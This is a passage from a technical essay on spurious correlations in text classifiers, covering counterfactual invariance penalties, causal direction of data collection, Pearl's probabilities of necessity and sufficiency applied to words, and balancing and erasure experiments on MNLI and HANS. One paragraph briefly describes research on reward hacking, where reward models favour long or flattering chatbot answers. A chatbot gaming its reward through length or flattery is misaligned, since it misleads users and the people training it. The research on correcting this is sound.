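With helpful votes, the text causes the label, so the sensible comparison is between all positive and all negative reviews, whatever their label. Suppose half of the reviews of each sentiment cover a useful topic, and a classifier predicts "helpful" for exactly those. Suppose also that positive reviews get votes more easily because of the products involved. Out of 100 positive reviews, all 50 with a useful topic and 25 of the others are voted helpful. Out of 100 negative reviews, only 25 are voted helpful, all with a useful topic. The classifier predicts "helpful" for half of each group, as a classifier that ignores sentiment should. But among the reviews voted helpful,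 it is right about 50 of the 75 positive ones (67%) and all 25 negative ones (100%). A developer who compared only reviews with the same label would wrongly conclude that the classifier was using sentiment.

The two conditions generally conflict, so a developer who gets the direction of causation wrong will train the classifier to satisfy the wrong one.

### Experiments on reviews and sentence pairs

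Veitch and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT with a penalty added to the usual loss. The penalty, called maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between values of Z. One version compares all texts, and the other compares only texts with the same label.

They first planted a cue in Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery by attaching one of two meaningless endings to very common words, so that "the" might become "thexxxxx". They then chose reviews so that the ending matched the label 30% of the time, which made it a useful clue. The label was the star rating, so the label causes the text. After training with the same-label penalty, swapping the endings changed 1.4% of the predicted labels, compared with 2.8% for the best result with the overall penalty.

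A more natural test used sentiment as the unwanted factor in two datasets from the same store. In the first, the label was whether a review had many helpful votes, which readers cast after reading the text. In the second, it was whether the product was tagged "Clothing", which influences what the reviewer writes. In both training sets, the label applied to 30% of the positive reviews and 70% of the negative ones. Swapping favourable and unfavourable adjectives showed how much the predictions depended on sentiment. The penalty that matched the direction of causation reduced this dependence, but with the product tags, the overall penalty increased it.

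With the matching penalty, accuracy also fell much less when the correlation changed, though it was somewhat lower on data like the training set. Without any penalty, accuracy fell steeply as the correlation weakened and reversed. On the helpfulness data, it dropped below chance once the label applied to 80% of the positive reviews instead of 30%.

These results support the theory, but under conditions that favored it. Veitch and colleagues created the correlation with helpfulness by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews, and the correlation with product tags by selecting reviews. They therefore knew what mechanism produced each correlation, whereas developers usually don't.

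They also used MNLI, with negation words in the hypothesis as the unwanted factor. MNLI's writers received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the label causes the text. The same-label penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where it had been lowest, while reducing overall accuracy only slightly. The overall penalty brought no improvement. When the same-label penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every example.

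A penalty against negation words can help in a task where "not" often decides the answer, because a perfect classifier already satisfies the same-label condition. It predicts "contradiction" for every contradiction, with or without a "not", so there is no difference to penalise. Full counterfactual invariance to negation, by contrast, would prevent the classifier from using "not" even in sentences whose meaning depends on it. The MNLI result is therefore good evidence for the penalty, but not for making a classifier invariant to negation.

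### The distance between the conditions and invariance

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier can meet their conditions without being invariant. Fawkes and Evans (2023) proved in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that meeting the conditions does not guarantee any minimum share of cases in which the output would stay the same.

For a contrived example, suppose a classifier predicts that long reviews are positive if they mention Adam Sandler and negative if they mention Hugh Grant, and does the opposite for short reviews. If half the reviews are long for every combination of actor and label, reviews mentioning either actor get a positive prediction half the time. The predictions are independent of the name, yet swapping the names would change every one of them. Real classifiers are unlikely to behave this way, and in the Amazon experiments the penalty did reduce sensitivity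 to edits. Still, developers who can edit the texts should also test the classifier on edited versions.

Fawkes and Evans also found that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a strictly invariant classifier can use only features that Z does not affect at all. If Z affects everything, the classifier has to give every text the same answer. How much of a text the classifier can use therefore depends on the choice of Z. Invariance to an actor's name rules out little of a film review, because replacing the name changes only two words. Invariance to genre could rule out nearly the whole review, because if the film had been a horror film instead of a romantic comedy, the reviewer would have described different scenes and probably written most sentences differently.

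Even when something is left, requiring invariance can discard good evidence. Veitch and colleagues give an example in which the text contains a mark exactly when the label is positive and Z is present. In every setting, the mark proves that the label is positive, but an invariant classifier must ignore it because removing Z would remove the mark. They proved that when the association is purely spurious and certain other conditions hold, the best invariant classifier is also the safest choice against the worst possible change in the correlation. If the association is not purely spurious, the developer may be giving up accuracy in every setting without any benefit.

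### Why a correlation without an effect might not last

The main practical argument for the causal definition is that correlations without a causal effect are less likely to hold when a classifier is used on new texts. Eisenstein bases this on the principle of sparse mechanism shift, according to which complex systems consist of fairly independent parts and a new setting usually changes only a few of them. He adds that in language, frequencies vary between settings more than basic facts about words do. A different group of diners is enough to make α negative, so that sushi gets the praise, whereas "delicious" would become an insult only if the language itself changed.

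A correlation that doesn't reflect a causal effect is likely, but not certain, to be unstable across settings. A correlation due to confounding lasts as long as its common cause keeps working in the same way. Causal relations can also appear to shift if an unobserved cause differs between settings.

The largest direct test, Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used tabular data about people and institutions rather than text. Its 16 tasks included predicting whether someone has diabetes or will vote. For each task, Nastl and Hardt compared models trained only on the features that most clearly influence the outcome with models trained on all the features. The models trained on all the features were more accurate in all 16 tasks, both in the original setting and in a new one, and their accuracy dropped no more in the new setting than that of the other models.

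Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of these tasks. Many of the supposedly causal features were among those that shifted most between settings, while many of the others barely shifted. This suggests that some features were misclassified or that there were hidden confounders. The researchers also ran a simulation in which the outcome depended on one causal feature and several non-causal ones. The model that used every feature performed better as long as the non-causal relations stayed the same, and worse when their sign reversed.

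Both results fit the idea that relying only on causal features is safer when the shift is large but needlessly discards useful features when it is small. Machlanski and colleagues also point out that a doctor who diagnoses an illness from its symptoms is reasoning from effects to a cause, and would be foolish to ignore the symptoms. Review classifiers are in a similar position. If the reviewer's opinion caused the text, every word is an effect of that opinion, and a classifier restricted to causes of the label could not use any of the text.

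### Which came first, the text or the label?

The definition of "spurious" depends on the direction of causation, as do the conditions for invariance. Editing a published review does not change what its author thought of the film, so if the label is the author's opinion, no word affects it, and "amazing" becomes as spurious as "Spielberg". Eisenstein, whose grammar treats the text as the cause of the label, notes that when the label causes the text, one can instead ask whether a different opinion would have changed the word. A reviewer who had hated the film would still have named its director but would not have called it amazing. This test classifies both words as intended, but choosing it requires knowing whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

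Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, propose inferring causal direction from how people collected the data. If someone produced the text from the label, or the label from the text, whichever existed first is usually the cause. The opinion behind a review therefore causes its text, while a sentence causes its grammatical annotation, since linguists annotate sentences that already exist. In intent classification, the direction depends on whether writers stated their intent before writing or other people guessed it afterwards.

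Jin and colleagues expected models to adapt to a new kind of text more easily when the text comes before the label than when the label comes first. When annotators label existing texts, a change in the texts need not change how annotators read them. When the label comes first, a change in how people write may also change which label goes with a given wording. In published results on adapting models, the average improvement was 5.18 for 22 tasks in which the text comes first and 1.26 for 11 tasks in which the label does. This agrees with the prediction, but the tasks also differ in many other ways, and Jin and colleagues warn that research effort and selective reporting may have exaggerated the difference.

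The causal direction between a review's text and its rating may vary, even within a single dataset. Some people decide on a rating and then justify it, while others write down the good and bad points and use those to arrive at a rating. In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish the two cases using a finding from psychology that quick judgments of an experience depend mostly on its most intense moment and its end. They used a program to score the sentiment of each sentence. They concluded that the text had led to the rating if the rating was closer to the average score of all the sentences, and that the rating had come first if it was closer to the average of the most extreme sentence and the last one.

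| Dataset | Text led to the rating | Rating came first |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 56% | 44% |
| Amazon | 54% | 46% |
| App reviews | 39% | 61% |

The percentages are uncertain because nobody asked the reviewers how they wrote their reviews. One example shows how fragile the method is. A four-star review of a casino bar has sentences scoring 4.57, 4.67, 4.53, 4.20 and 1.60 on a five-point scale. The overall average is 3.91, and the average of the most extreme and the last sentence is about 3.14, so the method concludes that the text came first. But the sentence that scored 1.60 is praise, advising readers to ask for two dipping sauces "because one just won't do". If that sentence had scored 4.5, the two averages would be about 4.49 and 4.59, nearly a tie. Still, a dataset of reviews probably contains both processes, and no single condition from the table above fits a mixture.

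Labels can also come from an annotator who reads a finished review and infers what rating the reviewer gave. Lyu and Jin (2023), in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, distinguish this annotator from both kinds of reviewer. Here the text does cause the label, so editing "amazing" may well change it.

### Judgments that the data cannot supply

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved that no single independence condition is right for every dataset. The correct one depends on whether the label causes the unwanted feature, a confounder links the two, or selection links them. Under restrictive assumptions, a program can infer which of these applies from data collected in several settings, but in general a person has to specify it. Kaur and colleagues tested different conditions on images of handwritten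 digits whose colour and rotation both varied between settings. A penalty enforcing independence overall gave 24.1% accuracy, and one enforcing independence among examples with the same label gave 32.2%. Choosing a suitable condition for each feature gave 54.1%.

Eisenstein concludes that any useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the task. Researchers will probably never have a complete causal model of language, but partial knowledge is often enough. Anyone who understands film reviews knows that an actor's name should not change the sentiment, and can test or train a classifier accordingly.

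The same need arises when researchers apply these ideas to chatbots. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied the penalty from Veitch and colleagues to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training and tend to favour long or flattering ones. The method is attractive here because it is hard to say what a 100-word answer would have been at 50 words. Wang, Zhao and colleagues say they aim to learn true causality, but explain in a footnote that "true" means what the user believes is true.

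Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, made the judgment an explicit step. They built about 2,500 pairs of requests that differed only in the race or gender mentioned. They used a policy written with experts to label whether the answers to each pair should match, should differ, or could acceptably do either. Standard reinforcement learning made a model more helpful but also increased the differences between its answers to the two versions of a request. Training the model to give equally good answers to pairs that should match reduced this effect without eliminating it. Demir and colleagues call the labels contestable and plan to release the pairs without their evaluation rubrics, to avoid presenting their own judgments as ground truth.

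## Necessary features and sufficient features

Under the causal definition, neither "not" nor "amazing" is spurious, because changing either word can change the label. But "amazing" usually makes a remark favourable by itself, while the effect of "not" depends on what it negates. Joshi and colleagues capture this difference by asking how often a text would lose its label if the feature were different, and how often a text would gain the label if someone added the feature.

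### Oxygen and fallout

Both questions come from Pearl's *Probabilities of causation* (1999), which analyzes what it means to say that one event caused another. One of its examples is a fire in a room. The fire would not have started without oxygen, so oxygen was necessary. But most rooms contain oxygen and never burn, so oxygen is far from sufficient.

Pearl turns each idea into a probability. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither occurred.

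The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) can differ greatly. Pearl uses data on children in southern Utah, where 30 of 69,160 with high exposure to nuclear fallout died of leukaemia, compared with 16 of 59,026 with low exposure. If fallout never prevents leukaemia and the two groups are otherwise comparable, PN is about 0.375 and PS is about 0.00016. This means that a child who died after high exposure would have had a 37.5% chance of surviving with low exposure. High exposure would have killed fewer than 2 in 10,000 of the children who had low exposure and survived.

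### From causes to words

To apply this to text, Joshi and colleagues separate a feature x from its context c, which is the rest of the text. Let Y(X = x) be the label the text would have with the feature in place, and Y(X ≠ x) the label it would have with something else there. Then

PN(x, y | c) = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, c, Y = y )

PS(x, y | c) = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, c, Y ≠ y ).

The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that replacing the feature changes the label, given a text that has both. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that adding the feature makes the label appear, given a text that has neither.

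Both depend on the context. "Not" usually has a high PN for contradiction, but "The woman was happy" contradicts "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" with or without the "not". Replacing the film title "Titanic" normally leaves a review's sentiment alone, but might change it in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". Joshi and colleagues therefore average over contexts:

PN(x, y) = Σ PN(x, y | c) · P(c | X = x, Y = y),

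where the sum runs over all contexts c. They average PS in the same way, over the contexts of texts that lack both the feature and the label.

Joshi and colleagues then define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS. Under a strict reading, a feature is spurious unless it produces the label in every context. They admit that this may be too strict, since context can modify the effect of almost any feature, which would make all features spurious. In practice they call a feature non-spurious if its PS is high, without fixing a cut-off. Classifying features by both PS and PN gives a grid.

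| | Low PS (spurious) | High PS (not spurious) |
|---|---|---|
| **Low PN** | Irrelevant: "Titanic" in a review | Sufficient but replaceable: "the movie is brilliant" among other praise |
| **High PN** | Necessary: "not" and word overlap in NLI | Sufficient and necessary: "the movie is brilliant" in an otherwise neutral review |

Joshi and colleagues use "the movie is brilliant" as their example of high PS. Its PN depends on the rest of the review, so it appears in both cells on the right.

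Its PS is also uncertain. IMDB has no neutral reviews, so PS has to be measured there by adding the sentence to negative ones. "The movie is brilliant" would probably make a neutral review positive, but at the end of 300 words about wooden acting, it would read as sarcasm or a mistake. For negative reviews, Joshi and colleagues say only that the sentence is likely to raise the sentiment score, which does not necessarily change the label.

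The word "spurious" usually implies that a model should not use a feature. In the left column of the grid, it means only that the feature is not sufficient by itself, which is true of "Titanic" and "not" for quite different reasons. The grid also relies on the assumption that editing a text can change its label. If the label is the reviewer's private opinion, edits cannot change it, so every word has a PN and PS of zero.

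### The doctor and the actor

The word "not" can clearly be necessary. For word overlap, Joshi and colleagues give an example with the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor". They start from a hypothesis that shares nearly all its words with the premise and change one word at a time.

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| The actor paid the doctor. | entailment |
| The teacher paid the doctor. | neutral |
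| The actor liked the doctor. | neutral |
| The actor paid the guard. | neutral |
| An actor paid the doctor. | entailment |

Replacing a word in the hypothesis at random will usually remove the entailment, because most words that fit are not synonyms of the original. Word overlap therefore has a high probability of necessity (PN) for entailment. It is not sufficient, because swapping the subject and object, as some HANS pairs do, keeps the overlap but removes the entailment.

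Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure PN. They had a language model replace the feature in 20 randomly chosen examples and labelled the results themselves. They estimated PN at 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. If there were 20 examples for each feature, the true value for negation could easily be between about 0.6 and 0.9, so the estimates don't show whether negation or word overlap has the higher PN, though both are clearly higher than punctuation.

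They did not measure PS for any feature. They argue that knowledge of the task is often enough to tell whether PN and PS are high or low. They list the work of measuring them as a limitation, because somebody has to read every altered text.

### What a model should do with each kind

A model should ignore irrelevant features but use necessary ones together with their context, so checking that a prediction stays the same when a feature is swapped is a fair test only for irrelevant features. According to Joshi and colleagues, relying on "not" is a fault only when the model ignores the other words that the label depends on. This can happen because "not" nearly always appeared with one label in training. It can also happen without this skew, if the model never learned how "not" combines with other words, as in a double negation.

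A tester has to keep the necessary feature and change its surroundings to find this fault. HANS does this for word overlap, but the new surroundings introduce other difficulties, such as passive sentences or adverbs like "probably". A model may fail because it relies on overlap or because it has rarely seen such constructions. RoBERTa-large classified 56.2% of the non-entailed HANS pairs correctly, but 93.6% of the non-entailed pairs with high overlap in MNLI. The low score on HANS is therefore weak evidence about the effect of overlap alone.

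This advice is sound, and it does not depend on the exact formulas. The formulas themselves run into trouble on some very short texts.

### Two adjectives that do the same work

In "a brilliant, superb film", the phrase stays favourable if either "brilliant" or "superb" is changed to "long". Each adjective therefore has a probability of necessity (PN) near zero, although replacing both would remove the praise.

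Pearl discusses the same structure with a firing squad. Two accurate riflemen shoot a prisoner on the captain's signal. The prisoner would have died without the first rifleman's shot, so the PN of that shot is 0. Its PS is 1, because the shot would have killed him even if the court had ordered no execution. Similarly, "brilliant" can have a high PS even when its PN is low. Adding it to "a long film" makes the phrase favourable, but adding "Spielberg" would not.

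PS also falls in longer texts. Suppose a review counts as positive if more than half of its remarks are favourable, and all patterns of remarks are equally common. Changing one remark then changes the label only when the others are evenly split. If T is the probability of such a split, the PN and PS of a favourable remark both equal 2T/(1 + T).

| Remarks in the review | Chance that the others are evenly split | PN and PS of one favourable remark |
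|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 21 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 101 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

In a long review, every favourable remark falls close to the corner of the grid that contains "Titanic", even though the label depends only on such remarks. The remarks' values never reach zero, so the numbers still distinguish a remark from a title, but the labels "low" and "high" do not. The grid also has no natural place for a feature that contributes a little to the label in every text.

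Philosophers call the case of the two adjectives overdetermination. One remedy is to treat the adjectives as a set, which has a high PN. Another is Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, which Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*. Responsibility equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the candidate. Only "superb" has to change before the sentiment depends on "brilliant", and vice versa, so each adjective gets 1/2. "Spielberg" gets 0, because no change to the other words would make the sentiment depend on the name.

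Urbaniak and colleagues also consider a harder case, in which one cause prevents another from taking effect. A bank rejects all women and checks the credit of men only. A woman with bad credit applies and is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still rejected her, and better credit would not have helped her either. Neither her gender nor her bad credit was necessary by itself for the rejection, but the bank rejected her because of her gender and never checked her credit.

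Labelling rules can create the same pattern. Suppose annotators go by the rating if a review has one and read the wording only if it doesn't. In "Wonderful. 8/10", deleting either part leaves the label positive, but only the rating decided it. Urbaniak and colleagues handle such cases by holding intermediate steps at their actual values. Here the wording stays unread, so deleting the rating would remove the positive label. This correctly identifies the rating as the cause, but it requires a model of how the label was produced. A written labelling rule provides one, but nobody has a full model of how readers judge a film review.

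### "Not" and the fair coin

The second difficulty concerns the best-known necessary feature. Take four equally common sentences, a stripped-down version of Eisenstein's grammar.

| Sentence | Label | After adding or removing "not" |
|---|---|---|
| It was good. | positive | negative |
| It was bad. | negative | positive |
| It was not good. | negative | positive |
| It was not bad. | positive | negative |

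The PN of "not" for the negative label depends on the negative sentences that contain it. The only one is "It was not good", and removing "not" makes it positive, so PN is 1. PS depends on the sentences that lack both "not" and the negative label. The only one is "It was good", and adding "not" makes it negative, so PS is also 1 and the spuriousness of "not" is 0.

This conflicts with placing negation in the low-PS column. It also conflicts with common sense, since adding "not" to a sentence with an unknown adjective gives a negative sentence only half the time. In symbols, P(negative | do(not)) = 1/2, where "do" means that someone inserts the word regardless of the rest of the text. PS doesn't count the other half because it excludes sentences like "It was bad", which is already negative and would stop being negative if someone added "not".

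The calculation gives the same result for the positive label. Removing "not" from "It was not bad" makes it negative, and adding "not" to "It was bad" makes it positive. The formulas therefore make "not" perfectly sufficient for both labels, so they don't capture what people mean by "sufficient".

Pearl's paper has an example with the same structure, in which someone bets on heads or tails and wins if the guess matches a fair coin. Betting on heads wins half the time. But anyone who bet on heads and won would have lost by betting on tails, so PN is 1. Anyone who bet on tails and lost would have won by betting on heads, so PS is also 1. The word "not" corresponds to betting on heads, and "good" corresponds to the coin landing heads. Pearl sees no paradox here, because PS measures whether a cause can produce an effect that is absent, not how reliably the cause leads to the effect across all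 cases.

Negation has a lower PS in NLI, which has three labels, than in the four sentences. Suppose that hypotheses without "not" are entailed, neutral and contradicted equally often, and that "not" negates the whole hypothesis. Adding it then swaps entailment and contradiction and leaves neutral hypotheses neutral. PS for contradiction is computed over the entailed and neutral hypotheses, half of which become contradictions, so it is 0.5, which is still hard to call low. P(contradiction | do(not)) is 1/3, the same as without the word.

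The claim that negation has low PS therefore fits the ordinary meaning of "sufficient" better than it fits the formula. A definition based on P(label | do(feature)) would agree with the ordinary meaning, but it could not replace PN. Adding either "not" or "Titanic" to the four sentences doesn't change the overall share of negative ones. PN is 1 for "not" and 0 for "Titanic", which is the distinction a developer needs.

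The coin example also shows why we cannot calculate PN and PS from counts. Pearl imagines a bookie who bases the payout on the coin and ignores the bet. The player still wins half the time, but PN and PS are now both 0. *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives formulas for the range of possible values when the available data do not determine PN and PS exactly. For "not" in the four sentences, the formulas allow any PN from 0 to 1, even if an experiment has established the exact effect of inserting the word at random.

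Researchers can measure PN and PS for text because a reader can compare "It was good" with "It was not good", whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Joshi and colleagues mention that measuring them for text takes human effort.

### The choice of replacement words

Pearl's definitions cover causes that are either present or absent. A word has thousands of alternatives, so its probability of necessity (PN) also depends on what replaces it. Joshi and colleagues replace it with a random word that fits the context, and suggest using a language model to choose the replacement.

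In "The film was not good", replacing "not" with "very" reverses the sentiment, while replacing it with "hardly" does not. If words like "hardly" make up 30% of the replacements, the probability of necessity (PN) of "not" in that sentence is 0.7. A language model also tends to produce words that match their surroundings. It will probably fill the gap in "a ___, superb film" with another word of praise, which lowers the PN of "brilliant" further.

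Whether word overlap counts as necessary can depend on how the words are replaced. Replacing "actor" with "teacher" reduces the overlap and removes the entailment. Rewriting the hypothesis as "The performer gave the physician money" reduces the overlap much more but keeps the entailment. Overlap is therefore necessary under the first kind of replacement but irrelevant under the second, where the label depends on who did what.

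Ravuru and Srivastava used edits meant to preserve the label, so the PN of overlap in their experiment should be zero by design. Removing the overlap still lowered the predicted probability of entailment by 15 percentage points on average. If the edits did preserve the label, the models relied on repeated wording more than the meaning justified. This does not contradict the 0.7 that Joshi and colleagues found, because the two experiments changed different things but used the same name for them.

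Urbaniak and colleagues have the analyst explicitly choose the distribution of replacement values. This seems right for text too, because a word's PN means little unless the researcher also reports what replaced the word.

### Training models to prefer necessary and sufficient features

Joshi and colleagues took the idea of applying PN and PS to features from Wang and Jordan's *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021). Wang and Jordan had a different aim, which was to make a model's internal representation contain only features that are both sufficient and necessary. They call sufficient features non-spurious and necessary ones efficient. In a classifier of dog photos, grass is spurious because adding grass to a picture does not put a dog in it. A feature that requires both a dog's face and four legs is inefficient because the picture still shows a dog if one leg is hidden.

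To combine the two demands, they use Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), the chance that the label would appear with the feature and disappear without it. It is a weighted sum:

PNS = P(feature and label both present) · PN + P(both absent) · PS.

In the four sentences, this gives 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 for "not".

Wang and Jordan use the same two probabilities as Joshi and colleagues, but they classify features that work only in combination differently. In one simulation, a label is usually 1 when two features are both present. Each feature is necessary but not sufficient, so both would be spurious by Joshi and colleagues' definition. Wang and Jordan call both non-spurious because they measure each feature while holding the other fixed.

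PNS usually cannot be calculated from data, so Wang and Jordan train models to increase a lower bound on it:

PNS ≥ P(label | do(feature)) − P(label | do(no feature)).

For "not" in the four sentences, the bound is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, although the true PNS is 1/2. Considering each word by itself would therefore give no reason to keep "not". Holding the adjective fixed at "good" raises the bound to 1 − 0 = 1, so methods for language need to hold the other features fixed.

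Their experiments on text do not really test this. In one, they added "as", "also", "am" and "an" to positive reviews, and their method relied on more relevant words, whereas ordinary logistic regression picked up the planted ones. In another, they used three review datasets from Wang and Culotta, each with an ordinary test set and a counterfactual one.

| Dataset | Ordinary test, logistic regression | Ordinary test, Wang and Jordan | Counterfactual test, logistic regression | Counterfactual test, Wang and Jordan |
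|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-L | 66.9% | 64.5% | 59.1% | 64.2% |
| IMDB-S | 83.6% | 68.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% |
| Kindle | 85.0% | 61.8% | 46.8% | 57.2% |

The method gained 5 to 10 points on the counterfactual tests and lost 2 to 23 on the ordinary ones. Its accuracy was steadier, but on Kindle it gained 10 points on the counterfactual test and lost 23 on the ordinary one. Each feature it learned was a weighted average of word counts, which cannot by itself express that "not" reverses "good". The words planted in the first experiment were irrelevant features, so that experiment shows only that the method can avoid features of that kind.

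Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, applied PNS to BERT. They fine-tune the model while encouraging the numbers in its last internal layer to be independent of one another. Then they freeze everything except the final step, which turns those numbers into a prediction, and retrain that step. During retraining, they set each number to zero in turn, measure how the output changes, and reward a high estimated PNS. They also give more weight to the kinds of examples the first model got wrong. They report better results than competing methods on most of the four text classification tasks they tested.

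The gains may be real, but Zhou and Zhu's PNS is not Pearl's. They measure whether removing a number changes the model's prediction, whereas Pearl's quantity would concern the true label. If a classifier relies heavily on "Spielberg", removing the number that encodes the name will change its prediction, and the name will look necessary. The bound they print also subtracts the probability that the label changes without the feature, when it should subtract the probability that the label stays the same. If this is more than a misprint, the training rewards numbers that make no difference. The extra weight on misclassified examples could alone explain some of the improvement.

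Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, also write about necessity and sufficiency, but they mean logical conditions for a model to work in new settings, not Pearl's probabilities. They argue that methods designed for new settings often do no better than ordinary training because most of them aim for sufficient conditions that nobody can verify with only a few training settings, and can violate necessary conditions in the process. One necessary condition is that the model's representation keeps all the information about whatever determines the label.

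That condition bears on negation all the same. Making a representation ignore "not" would discard something that determines the label.

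## What balancing and erasing do to a necessary feature

To stop a classifier from relying on a feature, developers usually balance the training data or erase the feature from the model's internal representation. Joshi and colleagues argued that both remedies suit an irrelevant feature but cause problems when the feature is necessary, meaning that changing it would probably change the label. They tested this on MNLI with RoBERTa-large, a pretrained model from 2019 that is small by current standards.

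Their main necessary feature was word overlap. They called a pair high-overlap if more than 80% of the hypothesis words also occur in the premise, and low-overlap if fewer than 20% do. To create an irrelevant feature, they added or deleted "!!" at the end of hypotheses until a quarter of all examples contained it and 90% of that quarter were neutral.

### Two tests of overlap that disagree

To test fairly whether a model relies on overlap, the tester has to keep the overlap high and change what surrounds it, so the result can depend on which pairs the tester chooses.

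Joshi and colleagues compared two sets of high-overlap pairs, HANS and a selection from MNLI's evaluation data. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model classified correctly.

| Model | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MNLI, entailed | MNLI, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

For BERT, the gap between entailed and non-entailed pairs is 86 points on HANS and 14 on MNLI. If overlap alone caused the errors, the two gaps should be similar, so the unfamiliar constructions in HANS probably account for some of the errors on HANS.

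However, the MNLI pairs may be too easy. A hypothesis that copies the premise and inserts "not" has high overlap, but a model can label it a contradiction from the "not" alone. The 93.6% could therefore understate reliance on overlap, and the 56.2% probably overstates it.

The same ambiguity appears with newer models. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) examines the components that help Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, connect separated parts of a sentence, as in "the book that she read", where "the book" is what she read. Amplifying these components by half raised accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%. The change did not target overlap, so HANS seems to measure grammatical skill as well, though the gain is small and accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

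*The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven open-weight models tend to infer a finished event from an unfinished one, as if "She was building a house" entailed "She built a house". The paper suggests that the models may be relying on overlap between the two sentences, but a model that understood verb tenses poorly would make the same mistakes.

### Training on one group and testing on the other

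For the balancing experiment, Joshi and colleagues discarded examples until every label was equally common within each group, then trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on both. Whether the training examples contained "!!" made little difference, but their degree of overlap mattered a great deal. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailed ones, even though overlap had not predicted the label in their training data.

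The likely reason is that the two groups require different knowledge. Inferring "It stayed cold for the entire week" from "It stayed cold for the whole week" depends on knowing that "whole" and "entire" are synonyms. Inferring "He stays in a cold place" from "He lives in the northern part of Canada" depends on knowing that northern Canada is cold.

Balancing can help with both irrelevant and necessary features, but for different reasons. An irrelevant feature like "!!" would be independent of the label if the data collection weren't biased, and balancing restores that independence. A necessary feature like negation would still affect the label, but balancing gives more weight to rare combinations, such as positive sentences with a double negation, so the model learns more from them. Its accuracy may still differ across groups because some combinations are harder than others.

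The comparison favours "!!", though. The researchers inserted it, so the examples with and without it contain the same kinds of sentences, which almost guaranteed good transfer. The overlap groups, by contrast, are two extremes, with everything between 20% and 80% overlap left out. A natural irrelevant feature might transfer less well than "!!". For example, reviews that mention Spielberg discuss different films from reviews that don't.

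Each model was also trained on only one group, whereas a developer who balances a dataset would normally train on both. The experiment is good evidence that removing a correlation doesn't give a model the skills missing from its training data, but weaker evidence of how well a model would do after balanced training on both groups.

### Erasing a feature by repeated projection

Erasure works on the model's representation of a text, a list of numbers that the final step turns into a prediction. In RoBERTa-large, the list has 1,024 numbers. Joshi and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed mainly to remove information about gender or race. It repeats three steps:

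1. Train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the unwanted feature from the representation. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.
2. Subtract from every representation the part that the probe used.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and stop when no probe does better than guessing.

If x is the representation and w the list of weights, the subtraction is

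x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w,

where w·x is the probe's score. Take a representation with only two numbers, x = (3, 4), and weights w = (2, 1). The score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, and w·w = 5, so the method subtracts 10/5 = 2 times the weights and leaves (−1, 2). The old weights now give −2 + 2 = 0. Every other text also gets a score of 0, so this probe has become useless.

One round of erasing is rarely enough because several combinations of numbers may carry the same information. When Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove gender from word representations, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network could still predict it with 85% accuracy, since the method removes only what a linear classifier can find.

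Joshi and colleagues first fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on data in which the feature and the label were independent. They then erased the feature from the model's representation in rounds, training new linear classifiers after each round to measure how much information about the feature and the NLI label remained. After around 300 rounds, overlap became much harder to detect and accuracy fell sharply on minority-group examples, such as high-overlap pairs that are not entailed. Erasing "!!" had little effect on accuracy. They concluded that erasing a necessary feature also destroys the combinations it forms with other features.

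Two further results complicate this conclusion. Removing overlap reduced average accuracy across all examples less than it reduced accuracy in the minority group. When they erased negation, average accuracy stayed much higher than when they erased overlap, then suddenly dropped. They had estimated that negation was at least as necessary as overlap, so necessity alone doesn't predict how much accuracy falls. This may be because negation words occur in only a minority of hypotheses, so errors on those hypotheses have a limited effect on the average.

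### Damage caused by the eraser itself

Each round removes one dimension, so 300 rounds remove up to 29% of a 1,024-dimensional representation. Some of the lost accuracy may come from removing that many dimensions, regardless of which feature is being erased.

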